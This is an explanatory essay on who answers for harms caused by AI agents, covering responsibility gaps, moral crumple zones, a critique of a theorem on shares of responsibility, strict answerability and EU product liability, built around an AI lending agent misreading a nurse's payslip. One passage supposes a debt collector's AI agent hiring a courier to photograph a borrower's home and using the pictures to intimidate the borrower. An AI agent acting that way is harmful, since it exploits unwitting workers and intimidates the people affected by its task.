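Even a lender that inspects its agent carefully will sometimes cause harm that nobody there foresaw. Suppose the provider and the lender both tested the agent on weekly payslips, and it read them correctly. Then a payroll company changes its payslip layout overnight. The next morning, before any audit could have found the fault, the agent mistakes the nurse's weekly pay for monthly pay and refuses the loan. Nobody was careless, but the nurse has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere and wants somebody to answer for it.

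### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave an argument that nobody can. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict a machine that learns its own way of working.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

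Matthias thought society must either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents this gap as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

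The second premise is often true of a single decision but not of many decisions taken together. The lender cannot predict which applicant its agent will wrongly refuse, but it can check a sample and learn that the agent is wrong about 1% of the time. Once it knows this, it can hardly claim to be surprised by an error. The first premise is too strict if it requires predicting the particular harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even without knowing in advance who that would be.

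The argument therefore works best for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Even the new payslip layout is a borderline case, since payroll companies do change their layouts.

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that Matthias had described only one of four gaps, the one that concerns blame.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | The provider and the lender both tested the agent with care. |
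| Moral accountability | People who understand and can explain their own part in a decision | An employee followed the agent's recommendation and cannot say why it made sense. |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A city uses the agent to award hardship loans and cannot tell residents how it decides. |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The provider's engineers think the lender checks new payslip layouts, and the lender thinks the engineers do. |

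The distinction is useful because a firm can address most of these. The lender could give its employees better training and records, and agree with the provider on who checks new layouts. These steps would still leave no one to blame for a harm that careful people caused.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that we can appropriately take an "objective attitude" towards AI systems, roughly by managing them rather than resenting them, so they do not undermine how we hold people responsible. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when they occur or why they would be so bad. When a storm destroys a house, for example, nobody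 is to blame, but the owner can still claim on the insurance.

Königs has a point that it is fine to blame nobody when nobody did wrong. But the lender, unlike a storm, chose to run the agent and profits from it. The nurse could accept that no one deserves blame and still reasonably expect an explanation and some money.

### Responsible for the gap itself

Responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how, in many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have prevented the execution alone. On a strict reading of the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, no individual is responsible.

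A lender would create the same gap by granting a loan only if both the agent and an employee approve. If both wrongly refuse the nurse, neither could have guaranteed the loan alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) suggests looking for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. Here, that includes the head of credit, who set the rule. If the head of credit had let the employee overrule the agent, the employee would have been responsible for any wrongful refusal, because they could have prevented it.

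Jiang and Naumov prove that if people or machines act one after another, once each and knowing what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible at some level: for the harm, for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm, and so on. This assumes that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm. But the responsible party may be the software, since the agent could also have avoided the gap by approving the loan. The researchers suggest that, for now, responsibility for what an AI system does should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

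### The person nearest the machine

People often fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

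A later case shows how hard it can be to tell a scapegoat from a person at fault. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both the operator's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

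The operator was at fault for neglecting a duty. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people are known to do badly. Similarly, if the lender disciplined an overseer for missing the nurse's payslip, it would be punishing a failure it had made more likely by allowing less than half a minute per file. Before blaming an overseer, a firm should ask whether a competent person with the same time and information would have caught the error. It could test this by planting the same error in other overseers' files.

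AI agents can also put outsiders in this position. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can already hire people through online platforms for physical tasks, and that they may not know what a task is for. Suppose a debt collector's AI agent pays a courier to photograph a borrower's home, then uses the pictures to intimidate the borrower. The courier is the only human at the scene and knows the least. Krook thinks the courier's liability under existing criminal law would probably depend on what they knew. He proposes making both the agent's users and the workers it hires strictly liable, without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. This seems fair to the users, who chose to run the agent. But it could turn the workers into new moral crumple zones, depending on how much the courts expect a courier to know.

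### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a mathematical result. They consider a group of people and AI agents who together cause some kind of harm, and divide responsibility for it into shares. They then set four conditions for a legitimate division:

- Only participants whose actions affect the harm may have a share.
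- Nobody's share may exceed the probability, given what they did and what they knew at the time, that this kind of harm would occur.
- At least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. A loan reviewer and an agent form such a loop if the reviewer corrects the agent, the agent adapts to the corrections, and the reviewer responds to its new behaviour.

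Tibebu and Shemtaga measure the agent's autonomy, Λ, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how far the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, Λ is 0.72. If a loop has several agents, its Λ is the lowest of their values.

They argue that the more autonomous the agent is, the less anyone in the loop can foresee what the loop will produce, so that nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ. The second condition then limits each participant's share to 1 − Λ as well. In a loop of *n* participants, the shares add up to at most

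*n* × (1 − Λ).

The shares must also add up to 1, which is impossible if *n* × (1 − Λ) is less than 1, or in other words if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

For one reviewer and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If Λ is 0.72, each can hold at most 0.28 of the responsibility, so together they hold at most 0.56 and at least 0.44 belongs to nobody. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a financial trading system whose smallest loop has three participants, Λ is 0.621 and the shares can add up to 1.137, slightly more than the 1 needed to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.70, the shares can add up to only 0.90, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

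The paper concludes that auditing and transparency cannot close the responsibility gap unless they make the agent less autonomous. A firm must therefore give the agent less autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or hold people responsible for more than they caused or could foresee. The theorem sets no limit on autonomy when an employee checks the agent's decisions but the agent never adapts to the employee, because there is no feedback loop. It would therefore set no limit for a lender whose staff signed 10,000 decisions a day without reading them.

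### Whether the conditions are reasonable

The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the conditions and on the claim that foresight cannot exceed 1 − Λ.

The limit on shares treats foreseeing a risk as if it meant expecting the harm. Suppose a manager knows that a new setting gives each applicant a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, and turns it on to save money. If the nurse is then wrongly refused, the manager's share of responsibility cannot exceed 0.01, so the manager is nearly excused despite knowingly imposing the risk. By the same rule, a drunk driver would have almost no responsibility for a crash, because most drunk drives end without one.

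The limit also depends on how the harm is described. The nurse has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused, but with 10,000 applications a day, someone almost certainly will be. So the manager's share could be at most 0.01 for "the nurse was wrongly refused", but nearly 1 for "an applicant was wrongly refused today".

This example also casts doubt on the claim that high autonomy keeps foresight below 1 − Λ. An agent may be unpredictable in each case even though its failures are predictable overall. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove a limit on how much a participant's information reveals about the outcome, but then treat it as a limit on how probable the outcome can be. These limits are different, because someone with no information about a lottery draw still knows that their ticket will almost certainly lose.

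Rare harms are a problem for these conditions even when no autonomous agent is involved. If two clerks jointly cause a harm to which each could have assigned only a 1% chance, their shares of responsibility add up to at most 0.02. Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is not true of most accidents. The conditions would leave much of the responsibility for ordinary accidents unassigned, which suggests that the problem lies in the conditions rather than in AI.

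The impossibility disappears if the lender passes each case through four participants instead of two, even if none of them has better foresight, because their shares can then add up to 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. Yet adding people who understand no more than the others usually makes it harder to find someone to answer for the outcome, because each can blame the rest.

A loop can also pass the test when much of the responsibility is assigned to software. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If two of the four participants are agents, the people's shares add up to at most 0.56, and the other 0.44 or more belongs to systems that cannot pay compensation or make amends. A firm that relied on the test could still declare this arrangement sound.

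The proof assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, so those who set up the loop may have no share of the responsibility. At the lender, that would exclude the head of credit who released the agent and the engineers who designed it, though both plainly affected the outcome. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's error without assigning any individual a share.

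Finally, responsibility need not be divided among those who share it. Suppose the agent misreads the nurse's payslip while a credit agency wrongly reports that the nurse has defaulted on a loan, and either mistake alone would have led to a refusal. If the lender and the credit agency each had to take half the responsibility, the lender would owe the nurse less of an answer merely because the agency had also made a mistake. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in distinguishing full from sole responsibility. On this view, both firms are fully responsible for the refusal, though neither is solely responsible.

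Compensation is different, because the nurse should not recover the same loss twice. But many legal systems let a victim claim the whole amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide it among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule, joint and several liability, to support requiring the shares to add up to 1. The rule fits Kiener's view better, since each wrongdoer owes the victim the full amount.

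The theorem draws attention to a choice that firms tend to avoid. If individuals answer only for harms they could have foreseen, nobody will answer for some harms. A firm that wants someone to answer for every harm must therefore ask some people to answer for harms that were not their fault. The theorem does not establish that accountability becomes impossible at a particular level of autonomy.

### Answering without fault

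Kiener argues that someone can be answerable for a harm that no one fully controlled. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. He calls this strict moral answerability.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of him to drive on and call it bad luck. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's parents an answer, because he caused the death and all drivers have a duty to guard against accidents. The answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", with an acknowledgement that the failure was beyond his control.

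To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to act on does not disappear. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but could not has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family.

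Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was sound. He adds that to be answerable, people must have had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing. If the child ran out too late for anyone to stop, the driver had no such chance.

Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues adopt from *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The driver had no chance to avoid the child at that moment, but he had earlier chances to protect pedestrians by checking his brakes and keeping to a safe speed. Taking these precautions was already a response to the reasons against harming someone. A firm that uses an AI agent takes the same kind of precaution when it sets the agent's limits in advance.

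This reply shows that we can ask the driver about his brakes. Shoemaker could accept that and still deny that the driver is answerable for the death, since a good answer about the brakes covers everything he controlled. Kiener's best support is how we expect the driver to behave afterwards. Even if the parents already know that he took care, it would be wrong for him to refuse to speak to them.

In business, the disagreement matters less. On both views, the nurse can ask how the lender guarded against misread payslips. Kiener's view adds that the lender owes the nurse an acknowledgement even if its precautions were faultless. That duty seems right for a firm that chose to expose applicants to the agent's mistakes, and it is easy to meet.

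Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. The engineers who designed the agent, the people who tested it and the head of credit who released it all contributed to the refusal and had duties to guard against such errors. But the nurse cannot question 50 people, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Jiang and Naumov warn that many responsible parties can also create a "circle of blame", in which each blames another.

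But the choice need not be arbitrary. The nurse can reasonably start with the lender, because it made the decision, holds the records and can reopen the application. Kiener suggests another solution, in which someone volunteers to answer so that others can fairly hold that person answerable. A firm could abuse this by having a junior employee "volunteer", which would create another moral crumple zone. The volunteer should therefore be someone who can get the facts and change the outcome, such as the head of credit.

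Kiener goes further. If people reliably answered for harm in this way, he doubts that we would need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. Whether or not he is right, answering for the harm does not compensate the nurse for the extra interest on the other loan.

### Paying without fault

Under negligence law, the nurse can recover money only by showing that the lender failed to take reasonable care, and in this example it took care. Under strict liability, the lender would have to pay anyway. Strict answerability differs from strict liability mainly in letting a person avoid blame by showing that they took every precaution.

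Suppose a lender takes reasonable care but still misreads 32 applicants' weekly payslips each working day, and each error costs the applicant $500 in extra interest. In a year of 250 working days, 8,000 applicants lose a total of $4 million. Under a negligence rule, they bear this loss. Strict liability would move it to the lender, which could spread it over 2.5 million applications at $1.60 each. The lender would also save $500 for every further error it prevented, whereas under negligence it has no financial reason to do more than reasonable care requires.

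A rule that applied only to AI could discourage its use even where it made fewer mistakes than people. If the lender had to pay for every error by its agent but only for careless errors by its employees, it might go back to having employees decide.

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to much of the software people use. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. Where several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

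Several of the rules deal with the features of AI that worried Matthias. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product left its control, but not if its own software update caused the defect.

Foresight still matters in one defence, which member states may limit. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is much stricter than Matthias's, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered and not on what this manufacturer could have predicted.

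But the directive would not help the nurse. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Purely financial losses and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. If a faulty AI heating controller burned down the nurse's house, its manufacturer could be liable even if it was not at fault, but a faulty loan refusal is not covered. Nor is the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the claimant would be a company and the data belonged to its business.

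The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The nurse could still seek compensation under the GDPR if the lender had broken that regulation, for example by refusing to let a human reconsider an automated decision. The lender would then have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If the lender had followed the regulation and taken reasonable care, the nurse would probably get nothing.

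Strict liability is harder to justify in criminal law, where a conviction carries blame as well as a penalty. Krook would apply it to the developers of AI agents for public harm and systemic risks, and would reserve offences that require intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. A criminal penalty would be inappropriate for the payslip error, since the nurse mainly needs a fresh decision and the money.

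The lender could provide both without a new law. It could promise to reconsider any refusal that was based on a misread document and to pay the applicant's extra interest, whether or not anyone was at fault. It could then recover part of the cost from the provider under their contract. The nurse would not have to find out which of them could have prevented the error.
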